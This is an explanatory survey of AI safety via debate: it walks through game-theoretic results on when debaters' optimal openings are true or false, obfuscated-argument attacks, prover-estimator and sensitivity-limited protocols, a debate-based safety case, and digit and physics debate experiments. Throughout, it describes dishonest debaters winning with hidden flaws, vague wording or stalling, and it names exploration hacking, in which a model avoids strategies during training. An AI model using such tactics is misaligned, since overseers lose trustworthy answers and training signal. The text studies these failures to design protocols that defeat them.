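When the two answers differ, one debater wants the judge's final belief to be as high as possible and the other wants it as low as possible. If both argue optimally, the belief ends at L when the debater pushing it down argues last, and at H when the debater pushing it up argues last. Arguing last is never a disadvantage in this model, so L is at most H. According to Lemma 8, the optimal answers are exactly those from L to H.

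Suppose L is 0.3 and H is 0.5, and Alice says 0.8 while Bob says 0.4. If Alice argues second, the belief ends at 0.5 and she scores 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. If Bob argues second, it ends at 0.3 and she scores 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. Her average is −0.3, the negative of the distance from her answer to the nearest point of the interval. If Bob had said 0.35, her scores would have been −0.15 and −0.45, with the same average. Each debater's average score falls by its own distance from the interval, whatever the other one says.

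The result therefore also holds when Alice answers first. Hearing her answer doesn't help Bob, because his best answer doesn't depend on hers. Alice's best openings are still those from L to H, as long as the random draw for speaking order comes after both answers. If Bob always had the last word, he would choose whichever end of the interval was farther from Alice's answer, and her best opening would be the midpoint, 0.4 in this example.

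If L and H both equal the true answer, that answer is Alice's single best opening. If the interval from L to H is wider but still contains the true answer, the true answer ties with false ones. If the true answer lies outside the interval, some false answer beats it.

### One fact too many

Proposition 9 shows that a debate is always long enough if the true answer depends on at most N facts and each debater can reveal N. Either debater can then reveal all the relevant facts without help, so the judge, L and H all end at the truth. Proposition 10 shows that debate can fail if the true answer depends on N + 1 facts. For some questions the best answer is off by 1, the largest possible error, in the worst world, and for others it is off by ½ on average.

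Suppose a rocket is safe to launch only if all ten of its critical parts are sound, and all ten are. The judge thinks each part is equally likely to be sound or cracked, so the judge's belief that the rocket is safe starts at 1/1024. Each debater can reveal three facts. The debater arguing for safety reveals three sound parts. The other has no cracked part to reveal, so it reveals irrelevant facts. Seven parts remain unknown, and the judge's belief ends at (½)⁷, or 1/128. The result is the same whoever argues second, so L and H are both 1/128. The only best opening answer is therefore 1/128, although the true answer is 1.

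When all K parts are sound and K is greater than the number of rounds, N, Alice's best opening answer is 2^−(K−N). Each extra round doubles it, so with ten parts it is 1/128 in a three-round debate, ½ in a nine-round debate, and 1 in a ten-round debate. If Alice truthfully answers 1 in the three-round debate and Bob answers 1/128, she scores −127/128. If the rules allow only yes or no, her best opening in that debate is no, even though the true answer is yes.

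Kovařík and Carey get an error of 1 with a single missing round by using facts that can take any value between 0 and 1. The question is whether N + 1 of them all equal exactly 1. The judge assigns zero probability to any unrevealed fact being exactly 1, so its belief that they all are stays at 0 until the last one is revealed.

Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair. It takes ten facts to show that the rocket is safe but only one to show that it is unsafe. If one part were cracked, the debater arguing against the launch would reveal it, and the judge's belief that the rocket is safe would immediately drop to 0.

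If the judge's prior is accurate, this failure is rare. All ten parts are sound in one rocket out of 1,024, and for every other rocket the best opening answer is the true one, so the average error is below 0.001. But suppose that each part is actually sound 99% of the time and the judge wrongly believes it is 50%. All ten parts are then sound in about 90% of rockets, and for each of these the best opening answer is 1/128. Kovařík and Carey note that a biased judge can make failures the norm rather than the exception.

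The failure also depends on the judge drawing no conclusions from silence. The debater arguing against the launch knew about every part and could have won by naming a cracked one. A judge who noticed this would infer that no parts were cracked, just as buyers in the economists' models infer low quality from a seller's silence. With such a judge, one round is enough to settle the rocket question. On some other questions, silence doesn't help the judge.

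### Questions that never settle

Suppose the judge wants to know whether the number of cracked parts is odd. If each of the ten parts is equally likely to be sound or cracked, the judge's belief stays at ½ until the debaters have revealed all ten, because a single unknown part leaves the chance at exactly 50%. With three facts each, either debater can keep the judge from learning about every part by talking about something else, so the only best answer is ½. The true answer is 0 or 1, so this answer is always off by ½.

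Here the judge learns nothing from what the debaters leave out, because a debater who wants the judge to conclude "odd" has the same reason to avoid the subject no matter which parts are cracked. If yes and no are the only answers allowed, both opening answers are ½ away from the interval, so the true and false answers tie. This is better than the launch question, where the false answer wins.

The judge's belief can also swing back and forth. Suppose there are five parts, the judge thinks each has a 1% chance of being cracked, and in fact all five are cracked. Because the judge expects every remaining part to be sound, each new crack makes the judge confident in the opposite answer.

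| Cracked parts revealed | Judge's belief that the number is odd |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 98% |
| 4 | 1% |
| 5 | 100% |

When each debater gets two facts, the last speaker can either reveal one more crack or change the subject, which lets them decide the result. L is below 5% and H is above 96%, so almost any answer is a best opening. Rockets like this would almost never come up if the judge's prior were accurate, but they would come up regularly if the judge badly underestimated how often parts crack.

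Irving and colleagues worried about the same pattern among people. They write that the method isn't working if each statement still swings the judge to the other side near the end of the debate. They suggest checking for this by asking for the judge's opinion at several points during the debate.

### Running out the clock

A debater can also waste time on purpose. Kovařík and Carey give an example with pairs of facts, where each pair is a very unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. If a problem is present without its fix, the true answer is 0. The problem and the fix are both so unlikely that they don't affect the judge's belief until somebody mentions them.

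Suppose Alice says a contract is valid, and three facts would prove it. Bob reveals that one of the signatories had been declared bankrupt, and the judge's belief falls to 0. Alice reveals that a court had lifted the bankruptcy before the signing, which restores the belief but uses one of her turns. If Bob has three such problems and each debater has five turns, she has only two turns left for her three facts. When Bob has the last word, she has to reveal her answers before he raises the problems, which takes as many turns. It is worse if each problem takes several facts to answer, because then one of Bob's turns uses up several of hers.

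### Swapping the speaking order

A developer can test for some of these failures by running a debate in both orders and comparing the scores. By Corollary 11, if both debaters give best answers, the one who argues second gains the distance between L and H. So if the order makes a large difference, the interval from L to H must be wide, and the worst-case error is at least half its width, or exactly half if the true answer is in the middle. Kovařík and Carey conclude that a debate with a large last-speaker advantage is probably far from tracking the truth.

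Passing the test doesn't mean the result is right. The test would catch the question about five cracked parts, but it would miss the launch question and the version of the odd-number question with even chances, because neither has a last-speaker advantage. L and H are both 1/128 for the launch question and both ½ for the odd-number question, and both values are wrong.

### Independent evidence

L and H also coincide when each fact is a separate piece of evidence about a single unknown, like the pros and cons of buying a particular car. Each such fact changes the judge's odds by a fixed factor, whatever else the judge has heard. Each debater's best strategy is to present the strongest evidence for its side, in any order. There is then only one optimal answer, the one the judge reaches after hearing the N strongest pieces from each side (Corollary 12).

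That answer can still be badly wrong. Suppose the question is how likely a painting is to be genuine, and the judge starts at 50%. Two pieces of evidence are each ten times as likely to turn up if the painting is genuine as if it is fake. Twenty others are each one and a half times as likely to turn up if it is fake. Together they make the odds about 33 to 1 against the painting, so the true answer is about 3%. With two facts per debater, the judge hears both strong pieces but only two of the weak ones, so the odds are 44 to 1 in favour, and Alice's single best opening answer is 98%. The judge wouldn't lean towards fake until the twelfth round.

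Because the debaters present their strongest evidence first, the judge can work out how much the rest could matter. After two rounds, no remaining piece of evidence against the painting can be stronger than the last one presented against it. If the judge knows that 18 pieces remain, the odds could still fall from 44 to 1 in favour to about 33 to 1 against, so the question is still open. If only four remained, the odds could fall no lower than about 9 to 1 in favour, and the judge could safely stop.

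Kovařík and Carey also study lists of facts in which each fact matters at most half as much as the one before. Each turn reveals one binary digit of one fact, so a debater can give a rough value and refine it later. After fifteen rounds, a best answer can be wrong by at most about 11% of the largest possible difference between two answers. But to be sure of this limit, a developer would have to know in advance which facts matter most.

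### Claims about many facts at once

In all these examples, the debaters can only reveal single facts. If they could make claims about whole groups of facts, as in the prime-counting game, the odd-number question would be easy, because they could halve the rocket just as they halved the range of numbers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduce the judge's work further. Suppose a question has sixteen parts. Alice combines the parts two at a time, then combines those results in pairs until she has the answer, writing down all fifteen results. Bob names one result that doesn't follow from the two values it was computed from. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes four bits, along with the named result and those two values, for seven bits in total. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that any judge would need at least four bits for a question that depends on all sixteen parts. If the debaters instead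 revealed one fact at a time, each would need sixteen turns. The protocol assumes that Alice is able to avoid mistakes and that Bob can always find one if she makes any.

Kovařík and Carey think broad claims of this kind will be critical to the success of debate. A debater who makes them can lose by contradicting its answer or an earlier claim, or by making a false claim specific enough for the judge to check. Their model doesn't include such broad claims, so the failures they found show what can go wrong without them. Some questions will still be too long to settle, because nobody knows how to break them into parts that a judge can check.

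### Saying that a question cannot be settled

Irving and colleagues want debaters to be able to open by admitting ignorance on questions that nobody can settle in the time allowed, provided they can defend the admission.

In Kovařík and Carey's model, Alice's number can't show that the debate is too short to settle the question. An answer of ½ could mean that the judge would hear strong evidence on both sides or nothing useful, and the 1/128 in the launch example looks like a confident no. Kovařík and Carey suggest letting the judge disregard a suspicious or uninformative debate, but a user who reads only Alice's first move after training would never see that ruling. The user would see the warning if Alice could open with "this debate is too short to tell."

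Irving and colleagues use a board game to explain how to defend such an opening. Suppose the question is which side wins with perfect play, and the debate allows only 100 moves. Alice says, "This game will go on too long to resolve in 100 steps." Bob then tries to win within 100 moves while Alice tries to hold out. If he succeeds, he has shown that the question can be settled, and otherwise she has shown that it can't.

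This gives Alice a strict incentive to tell the truth. She can say that the first player can force a win within 100 moves, that the second player can, or that neither can, and exactly one of the three is true. If she claims a win for one side, she has to play that side and win within 100 moves. If she says that neither can, Bob picks a side and tries to do the same. Alice can always win with the true opening, and Bob can always beat the other two, so the true opening is worth 1 and the others 0, even if the game is far too long for anyone to show who would eventually win.

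An admission is justified only if Alice can reach a long game against an opponent who is trying to avoid it, not merely because a long game is possible. People have constructed artificial games of Go with more than 10⁴⁷ moves, but professional games rarely last more than 400.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with two small game trees. One player tries to make the final number high and the other tries to make it low, and the question is whether perfect play ends at 4 or less. The debate covers only two moves, though some lines of play last three. In the first tree, the low player can always end the game at 4 or 2 within two moves, so the three-move lines don't affect the answer. The answer is yes, and a debater who pleads ignorance loses.

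In the second tree, the true result is 5. The high player moves toward the long line, and the low player can avoid it only by ending the game at 10, which is even higher. So play reaches the long line, and the debate stops there undecided. The high player has proved that two moves aren't enough.

### If ignorance always wins

Outside games, it is less clear what counts as a good defence. On the vacation question, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Irving and colleagues would have Bob respond by naming an advantage of Bali, which Alice would have to answer with an advantage of Alaska that the judge can't weigh against it. But almost any two destinations have advantages of different kinds, so a judge who is easily convinced that such advantages can't be compared would accept Alice's answer every time. Irving and colleagues warn that debate is useless if the best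 strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain.

Irving and colleagues run into the same difficulty with predictions that involve chance. If the question is where a random process will end up after 100 steps, Alice could present a run in which every step is plausible but all the luck goes one way, as if a fair coin had come up heads a hundred times. Bob may have no single step to attack. He could present another plausible run that ends somewhere quite different, which suggests that examples can't settle the question. But he could give the same reply to a typical run, so it works for honest and dishonest debaters alike. Irving and colleagues left open how to debate such questions.

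Alice will admit ignorance only if doing so wins more often than her other openings, so the judge must be neither too lenient nor too strict about accepting admissions. If the true answer wins 65% of the time and the judge accepts unjustified admissions 70% of the time, Alice will claim ignorance on a question she could have answered. If a question can't be settled, a plausible lie wins 60% of the time, and the judge accepts justified admissions only 40% of the time, Alice will tell the lie.

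Developers could detect the first mistake, because Alice would admit ignorance so often that the system would be of little use. Irving and colleagues point out that the second mistake is harder to notice. Alice gives a definite answer when she should have admitted ignorance, and Bob can't win by saying so, so the result of the debate doesn't reveal the mistake.

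## Protocols for flaws that are hard to find

A debate can also go wrong when there is plenty of time and both debaters know the answer. Bob may be certain that Alice's opening is false and still be unable to find the mistake in her argument for it. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano of the OpenAI debate team called this the obfuscated arguments problem. The team had found that a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question used in its debates.

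### One bad step among many

Suppose the question is whether 8,051 is prime. A number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, here just under 90. So if Alice opens with "prime", she is claiming that nothing from 2 to 89 divides 8,051. She splits this into two claims, that there is no factor from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 89. Bob knows that 8,051 is 83 times 97, so he challenges the second claim. Alice keeps splitting the range, and Bob keeps challenging the part that contains 83, until the judge only has to divide 8,051 by 83.

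If 8,051 is replaced with a 617-digit product of two huge primes, Bob can still learn quickly that the number isn't prime, because some tests detect this without finding a factor. But nobody knows a fast way to find the factors, and a widely used form of encryption relies on that. When Alice says that there is no factor in the lower half of the range and none in the upper half, Bob knows that one claim is false but not which, so he has to guess. Reaching a single number takes about a thousand halvings, so his chance of ending at the factor is about one in 2¹⁰²⁴. The judge checks the number he reaches, finds that it isn't a factor, and rules for Alice.

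*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this example, which goes back to Barnes and Christiano. A Bob with unlimited computing power could refute the false opening by choosing the right half every time. Against any real Bob, the lie is worth almost exactly 1, because the rules let unrefuted arguments stand. Inspecting Alice's internal processing would not help him, because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

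The trick also works without prime numbers. To argue for a false claim F, Alice can pick an unrelated statement S that she thinks is about 50% likely to be true, then claim both S and "if S, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these is false, but neither debater knows which. She can split each claim again with another uncertain statement, leaving exactly one false claim among the four. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and checking one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

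When Bob can't find the flaw in an argument for a false answer, his only honest reply is that there must be a mistake somewhere. If the judge accepted that reply, a dishonest Bob could use it against every long argument for a true answer. The two kinds of argument look much the same to the judge, because every step that anybody checks is correct in the sound one and nearly every step is correct in the flawed one. Changing the judge's default only determines whether obfuscated lies win or long arguments for the truth lose.

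An honest debater can sometimes explain why an argument is suspicious. For example, a judge could learn that factoring is known to be hard, so failing to find a factor is little evidence that none exists. But a physicist may distrust a way of setting up a problem only because similar attempts have turned out messy, and it is hard to turn that experience into an argument a layperson can check.

### Completeness and soundness

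A protocol that solves this problem must guarantee completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest debater with a true answer wins with probability at least c, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that a debater with a false answer wins with probability at most s if the opponent plays the honest strategy. A true answer therefore has an opening value of at least c and a false one at most s, so the gap between them is at least c − s.

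*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires c to be above ½ and s below it. Unlike the 2018 theorem, it also limits the computing power that the honest strategies may use.

### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras keep Alice from hiding flaws by making her write everything down. Suppose a person could settle the question through a long series of small steps. Alice writes out the result of every step, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads only that step and the earlier results it depends on. Alice wins if the step is correct, and otherwise Bob wins.

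Alice wins by default here, but Bob can repeat all the steps himself and compare results, which takes about as much work as an honest Alice would do. The lie about the 617-digit number fails at once, because Alice cannot write out a check of every possible factor. She could write out a run of the quick test with a false result, but Bob would rerun the test and point to the step where hers went wrong. An honest debater therefore always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge needs only a small, fixed number of human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the protocol doubly efficient because it keeps the work small for both the honest debaters and the judge.

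Brown-Cohen and colleagues' basic theorems have Alice always arguing for "yes", as in Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper. In a later variant, she chooses a solution to propose and writes out an argument that it works. A solution with a sound argument is worth 1, and an unsound one is worth 0. If there is no sound solution, she loses whatever she proposes, so a system in use would need a way to report that. Once the system is in use, they would keep running the debate without human judges and trust Alice's answer only as long as Bob finds no flaw, rather than rely on her first move alone.

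Human judgement is also noisy, so people may disagree about whether a step is right. In one example, Alice reviews the studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and she leaves one out because of a flaw in its method. She has to state how likely a person is to agree that the flaw is there, say 75%. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people and rules for Alice if close to 75% of them agree with her.

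With noisy judgement, the theorem gives a true answer at least a 60% chance of winning and a false answer at most 40%. That gap is large enough for training, and the majority verdict of roughly 130 debates would be right about 99% of the time. The theorem applies when small shifts in people's judgements cause only small shifts in the final answer. The number of judgements needed is constant, meaning it doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be large. If the final answer shifts by no more than the largest shift in any single judgement, the published constants require a sample of about 20 million judgements for one objection, though they were not chosen for practical use.

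A more basic limitation is that Alice has to write out the whole argument. If she has written a large piece of software, she would need to explain every part in enough detail for a person to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues restrict their guarantee to questions that a person could settle by reading the whole argument.

### Asking Bob for probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues return to splitting claims step by step, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The debate has a fixed number of levels, d, and runs as follows.

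1. Alice opens with yes or no, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into a few smaller ones that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each smaller claim provisionally true or false, which gives a provisional answer to the larger claim. Alice scores if this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
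5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and the debate continues with it from step 2. At the last level, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Alice also earns a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her opening answer. Bob loses whatever she gains. The burden of proof is now on Alice to show that Bob's probabilities are wrong, and she gains little if neither debater can find a mistake.

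The 617-digit number shows why this works. Alice opens with "prime" and splits the possible factors into eight ranges, one of which contains a factor. Suppose the judge could check a whole range at once. Under the old rules, Bob would guess a range and catch her one time in eight, so the lie would be worth 7/8. Now he says that each range has a 7/8 chance of being free of factors. Alice picks a range and says this is too low. Seven times in eight the range is free of factors, and she gains 1/8. One time in eight it contains the factor and she loses 7/8, so on average she gains nothing.

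If Alice knew which range contained the factor, she could score by betting against Bob there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues answer this by showing that Bob can work out what Alice can. They prove that for any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who uses only a limited number of calls to her model and whose probabilities she cannot tell from the truth on average.

If Bob lies by giving a true answer a low probability, he must either keep contradicting the truth until a person judges it, or switch to honest probabilities along the way and become inconsistent. An honest Alice gains points in either case. The points at stake grow at each level, so her final gain exceeds her earlier losses.

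This argument requires a condition called stability. If the probabilities of the smaller claims are each off by some small amount, the probability of the larger claim can be off by at most ρ times that amount. Without this limit, Bob could slightly misstate the probabilities of many smaller claims, with only a small penalty for each, and completely change the final result. The July 2026 version corrects a mistake in an earlier preprint's definition of stability that had invalidated the main theorem.

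When the condition holds and Alice can answer every smaller claim, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average by being honest, whatever Bob does. If she always lies, some strategy for Bob keeps her average close to zero. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the honest minimum is 1/256. Detecting a difference this small in training takes hundreds of debates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also state the result as a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then plays his best reply. In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, Alice's opening is true on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions. The conditions are demanding. With ρ = 4 and three levels, guaranteeing more than 95% true openings requires ε = 0.01. Alice's ability to answer the smaller claims and the stability of her argument may then each fail on at most one question in 25,600, and the debaters must come equally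 close to their best possible scores.

The proven limit on Bob's computing power is also loose, because it contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the theorem is useful only when Alice splits claims into very few parts. The proof also needs the true answers to construct Bob, so it shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training still has to find him.

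### Limiting how fragile an argument may be

Li and colleagues' October 2026 protocol relies on the same condition but is simpler to play. Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the smaller claims. He does not need to find the flaw or estimate probabilities.

They measure this dependence by sensitivity, which they show is equivalent to the stability limit in prover-estimator debate. Suppose Alice's conclusion is false and she has given answers to a set of smaller claims that support it. Bob picks one of her answers at random, with probabilities chosen to maximize his guaranteed chance of picking a false one, wherever the false answers are. The sensitivity is one divided by that chance.

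In the earlier example, Alice says that two thirds of the published papers support her claim. A random check has at least a ¼ chance of catching a lie, so the sensitivity is 4. The same calculation gives the sensitivity for other majorities.

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Chance that one random check catches a lie | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1/2 | 2 |
| 75% | 1/3 | 3 |
| Two thirds | 1/4 | 4 |
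| 60% | 1/6 | 6 |
| 55% | 1/11 | 11 |

A conclusion that requires every smaller claim to hold is much more fragile. If Alice says all 99 steps of a proof are correct, a single bad step makes her conclusion false, and a random check has a 1/99 chance of finding it, so the sensitivity is 99. The conclusion that the proof is wrong has a sensitivity of only 1. If she says step 17 fails and the rest are fine, Bob checks step 17 and always catches a lie.

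When some claims matter more than others, Bob assigns each claim i a weight tᵢ that is zero or more. Any set of claims whose reversal would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total that all the weights can have:

sensitivity = min Σ tᵢ, with Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every set of claims whose reversal changes the conclusion

He then picks each claim with a probability proportional to its weight.

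Alice starts the debate by answering yes or no. At each level she splits the current claim into smaller ones and answers them all. She loses at once if her answers don't support the claim, or if Bob shows that their sensitivity exceeds a fixed limit ρ. Otherwise Bob draws one of the smaller claims at random, and the debate moves to it. At the last level a human judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins if her answer matches the judgement. As in the OpenAI team's rules, an argument that Bob doesn't refute stands, but only if it is robust enough for random checks to be informative.

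Li and colleagues prove one guarantee for true openings and another for false ones. If Alice can split a true answer, level by level, into claims that she can answer correctly and that stay within the limit, she wins every time. If her opening is false, she loses with a probability of at least ρ^−d, whatever she does. This is because a false claim must have at least one false supporting answer, and Bob's draw picks a false one with a probability of at least 1/ρ. After d levels, the probability that the judge faces a false claim is therefore at least ρ^−d.

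With ρ = 4 and d = 3, one run is a weak test, because a lie may win it with probability as high as 63/64, while the truth always wins. If Alice has to win every run, a lie survives 64 runs at most 37% of the time and 300 runs less than 1% of the time, while an honest Alice wins all 300. These runs take 300 human judgements, whereas checking everything would take almost a million if each claim had 99 parts.

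An honest Alice can easily fail the requirement to win every run if human judges make mistakes. If judges wrongly reject a true claim 1% of the time, she wins all 300 runs only about 5% of the time. A designer could let her lose a few runs, but would then need many more runs to distinguish her 1% loss rate from a liar's rate of about 2.5%. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the final human judgement is always right.

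### When the truth has only fragile arguments

Both guarantees require a stable argument for the truth. If none exists, the rules imply that Alice may do better with a lie, though Li and colleagues do not state this explicitly.

Suppose a ship is seaworthy if all 99 of its critical parts are sound, and they are. A part is sound if most of its inspection reports find no fault, and a report is reliable if most of its measurements are good. The limit is again ρ = 4, with three levels. If Alice truthfully opens with "seaworthy", she has to claim that all 99 parts are sound. The sensitivity is 99, which is above the limit, so she loses immediately.

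If the first debater opens with "not seaworthy", she can say that one part is faulty, which has a sensitivity of 1. She then says that two thirds of the reports find a fault in it, and supports a false report with a false majority of measurements. Each majority has a sensitivity of 4, so Bob may catch her only one time in 16. The false opening can be worth up to 15/16, while the true one is worth 0.

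Repeating the debate 300 times would catch this lie almost every time, but the truth would still lose every time. Alice would then have nothing to gain from either answer, which is safer than rewarding the lie but gives her no reason to tell the truth. Designers could raise the number of levels to six, which in this example would let her group the parts in fours. A lie might then lose only one run in 4,096, and it would take almost 19,000 runs to cut the lie's chance of surviving below 1%.

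Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that Alice loses with a true answer if she has only unstable arguments for it, because their protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They suggest using prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, and handling mathematics separately by having the debaters write proofs that a computer can check.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes instability as a loss of usefulness instead of a danger, because the protocol then returns no answer. This holds only if somebody runs the debate. If users read only the opening, Alice would need to be able to say there that she has no stable argument, as with questions that would take too long to settle.

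### Beating every lie or having a reply to each

In prover-estimator debate, Bob has a good reply to each dishonest strategy Alice could use to defend a false opening, but his reply may depend on how she lies, much as the winning move in rock-paper-scissors depends on the opponent's move. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, one method of drawing claims works against every Alice. They call honesty a dominant strategy in their protocol and expect training to find it more reliably than a Stackelberg equilibrium.

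This matters for Alice's opening because Bob is learning too. If she finds a new way to lie under the prover-estimator rules, Bob may believe her false opening until he adapts. The false opening then earns her the same 1/256 as the truth, and any further mistakes he makes can earn her more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend several training updates to Bob for every update to Alice, so that she learns from games in which he is already close to his best reply. An honest Alice doesn't need Bob to be well trained, because her guarantee holds however he plays.

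The prover-estimator guarantee is also an average over many questions, and Alice can still do well by lying on a small share of them. Li and colleagues prove their result for each question separately, so on any question, a false opening has at least the minimum chance of losing.

### A limit for every protocol of this kind

Li and colleagues prove that no change to the rules can get far below the number of human judgements that the October 2026 protocol needs, even if the checker sees Alice's entire argument and has an honest Bob to help. If an argument has d levels, each with a sensitivity of at least ρ, the checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d human judgements to be right with probability 1 − ε. For ρ = 4, three levels and 99% reliability, this is 63, compared with about 300 under their own protocol.

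If a checker looks at only a few of the claims at the bottom, there is some other set of claims that the checker is unlikely to look at and whose reversal would change the answer. The checker would usually see the same evidence whether the answer was true or false, and so could not reliably tell which it was. The proof assumes that the claims at the bottom are all different, and that asking a person is the checker's only way to learn what that person would say.

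Dropping that last assumption would allow stronger results, as it does for problems with an exact mathematical definition. Li and colleagues doubt this can work for human judgement, because someone would have to write down the rules by which people judge. According to their summary, *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the need for a second debater when the answer survives errors in a small fraction of the judgements, or when the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. Human judgements might meet the first condition on some questions, but that condition closely resembles the sensitivity limit, so it offers little help with fragile arguments.

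### What a safety case needs from the equilibrium

These theorems describe debaters who have reached an equilibrium, so developers would have to show that their real debaters have reached one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what that would take for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The sketch is written with prover-estimator debate in mind. It requires honesty at equilibrium to hold even for debaters with realistic computing power, which excludes protocols that obfuscated arguments can defeat.

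The full argument has four claims. First, training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. Second, at any such equilibrium, the system gets at most a small share of questions wrong. Third, continued training during use keeps the error rate low. Fourth, this number of errors can't cause unacceptable harm in the work the system does. A theorem like the one for prover-estimator debate would support the second claim if its assumptions about stability and human judgement hold for the questions the system is actually asked.

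No such theorem supports the claim about reaching the equilibrium. The researchers worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training doesn't reinforce them. For example, Bob might never use a counterargument that would expose Alice. Alice's false openings would then keep winning, and the results would look stable even though Bob had a better reply. Developers would need evidence that neither debater is passing up much reward, and the researchers write that nobody yet knows how to get it.

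One of their early ideas is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her score drops sharply, Bob had not been using his best replies to her openings. If it barely moves, that is evidence that he was already near his best reply, but not proof, because he might have been avoiding certain arguments and kept avoiding them during the extra training.

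## What experiments show about true and false openings

An experiment can estimate the value of an opening by having strong debaters defend it many times before the same judge and counting the wins. Irving and colleagues did this in 2018 with a game about handwritten digits, in which an honest debater and a liar reveal pixels of a hidden image to the judge.

### The digit game as a test of both premises

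The judge was a small neural network trained to identify a digit from a few pixels chosen at random from its strokes. It was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four. Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed during the debates. Training it alongside the debaters would have required the correct answers, and debate is meant to work without them.

The debaters didn't learn anything either. A search program chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game, and it could check how the judge would react to any set of pixels. For each image, the program played the liar's side once with each of the nine wrong digits, and the liar won if any of them won. This is the right way to measure a false opening, because Alice needs only one lie that works.

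The honest debater's win rate measures how often true openings are defended when she goes first, and how often false ones are refuted when the liar does. Against a liar who had committed to a digit, she won 87.4% of debates going first and 90.4% going second with six pixels, and 83.8% and 86.7% with four. If true openings could always be defended and false ones always refuted, all four rates would be 100%.

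These averages can be broken down further using the copying argument, which says that an honest debater who can win going first can also win going second. If that were always true and the search played perfectly, every image would belong to one of three groups.

| Pixels revealed | Truth wins, every lie loses | Truth and every lie lose | Truth loses, some lie wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 87.4% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
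| 4 | 83.8% | 2.9% | 13.3% |

An optimal Alice would therefore tell the truth on most images but lie on about one in ten. Better debaters would not help with those images, because lying wins there with this judge and so few pixels.

Averaged over both speaking orders, the judge was right in 88.9% of six-pixel debates and 85.2% of four-pixel ones. Part of the gain over random pixels comes from the judge choosing between two digits instead of ten. The version without commitment is a fairer comparison because the judge picks from all ten digits, and the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong one. The honest debater won 74.4% of these games with six pixels and 59.7% with four, again averaged over both orders, which is still well above the results for random pixels.

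The honest debater does worse when the liar doesn't have to commit to a digit, because she has to rule out all nine wrong digits with the same two or three pixels. The liar can choose pixels that suggest an 8, then switch to a 3 if her next pixel makes the 8 unlikely. Once he has named a digit, she only has to make that one look less likely than the true digit.

The search is approximate, and its noise helps the liar, who needs only one success in nine attempts. Irving and colleagues reduced this advantage by averaging three games for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest debater's overall win rates were 87.7% with six pixels and 83.8% with four, so the averaging made little difference.

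The rule that debaters could reveal only pixels inside the strokes probably mattered more. It prevented an honest debater from pointing to an empty spot where an 8 would have ink. Successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, such as calling a 5 an 8 or a 4 a 9, and Irving and colleagues think the restriction is the likely cause. Some of the failures in the table may therefore reflect this rule, which kept the best refutation out of the debate, more than how easily the judge can be fooled in general.

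### Human debaters and physics puzzles

People arguing in ordinary language were much harder to hold to a claim than a program revealing pixels. Barnes and colleagues set a high target of 90% correct verdicts for their 2019 physics debates because they wanted honesty to have an advantage clear enough for participants to notice without a statistical test.

The team had begun with a statistical test. Paid online workers read short debates, and the team planned to compare their accuracy with that of people who saw no argument and people who read a single explanation of a right or wrong answer. The workers rushed, so the team switched to more careful judges who could question the debaters. That wasn't enough either, so the team began looking for ways a dishonest debater could win and changing the rules to prevent those wins.

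In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and raised a question about something else, which let him avoid the one point on which he would have had to commit himself.

Stricter rules forced debaters to defend particular claims, but a dishonest debater could then exploit vague wording in those claims. In another debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, he argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make it spill, but there is no such increase. He could use "the iceberg" in whichever sense protected the step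 under attack. The honest debater could explain the trick, but this did not work reliably in the little space she had. The team reported that cross-examination, its remedy for such shifts of meaning, looked promising in several examples.

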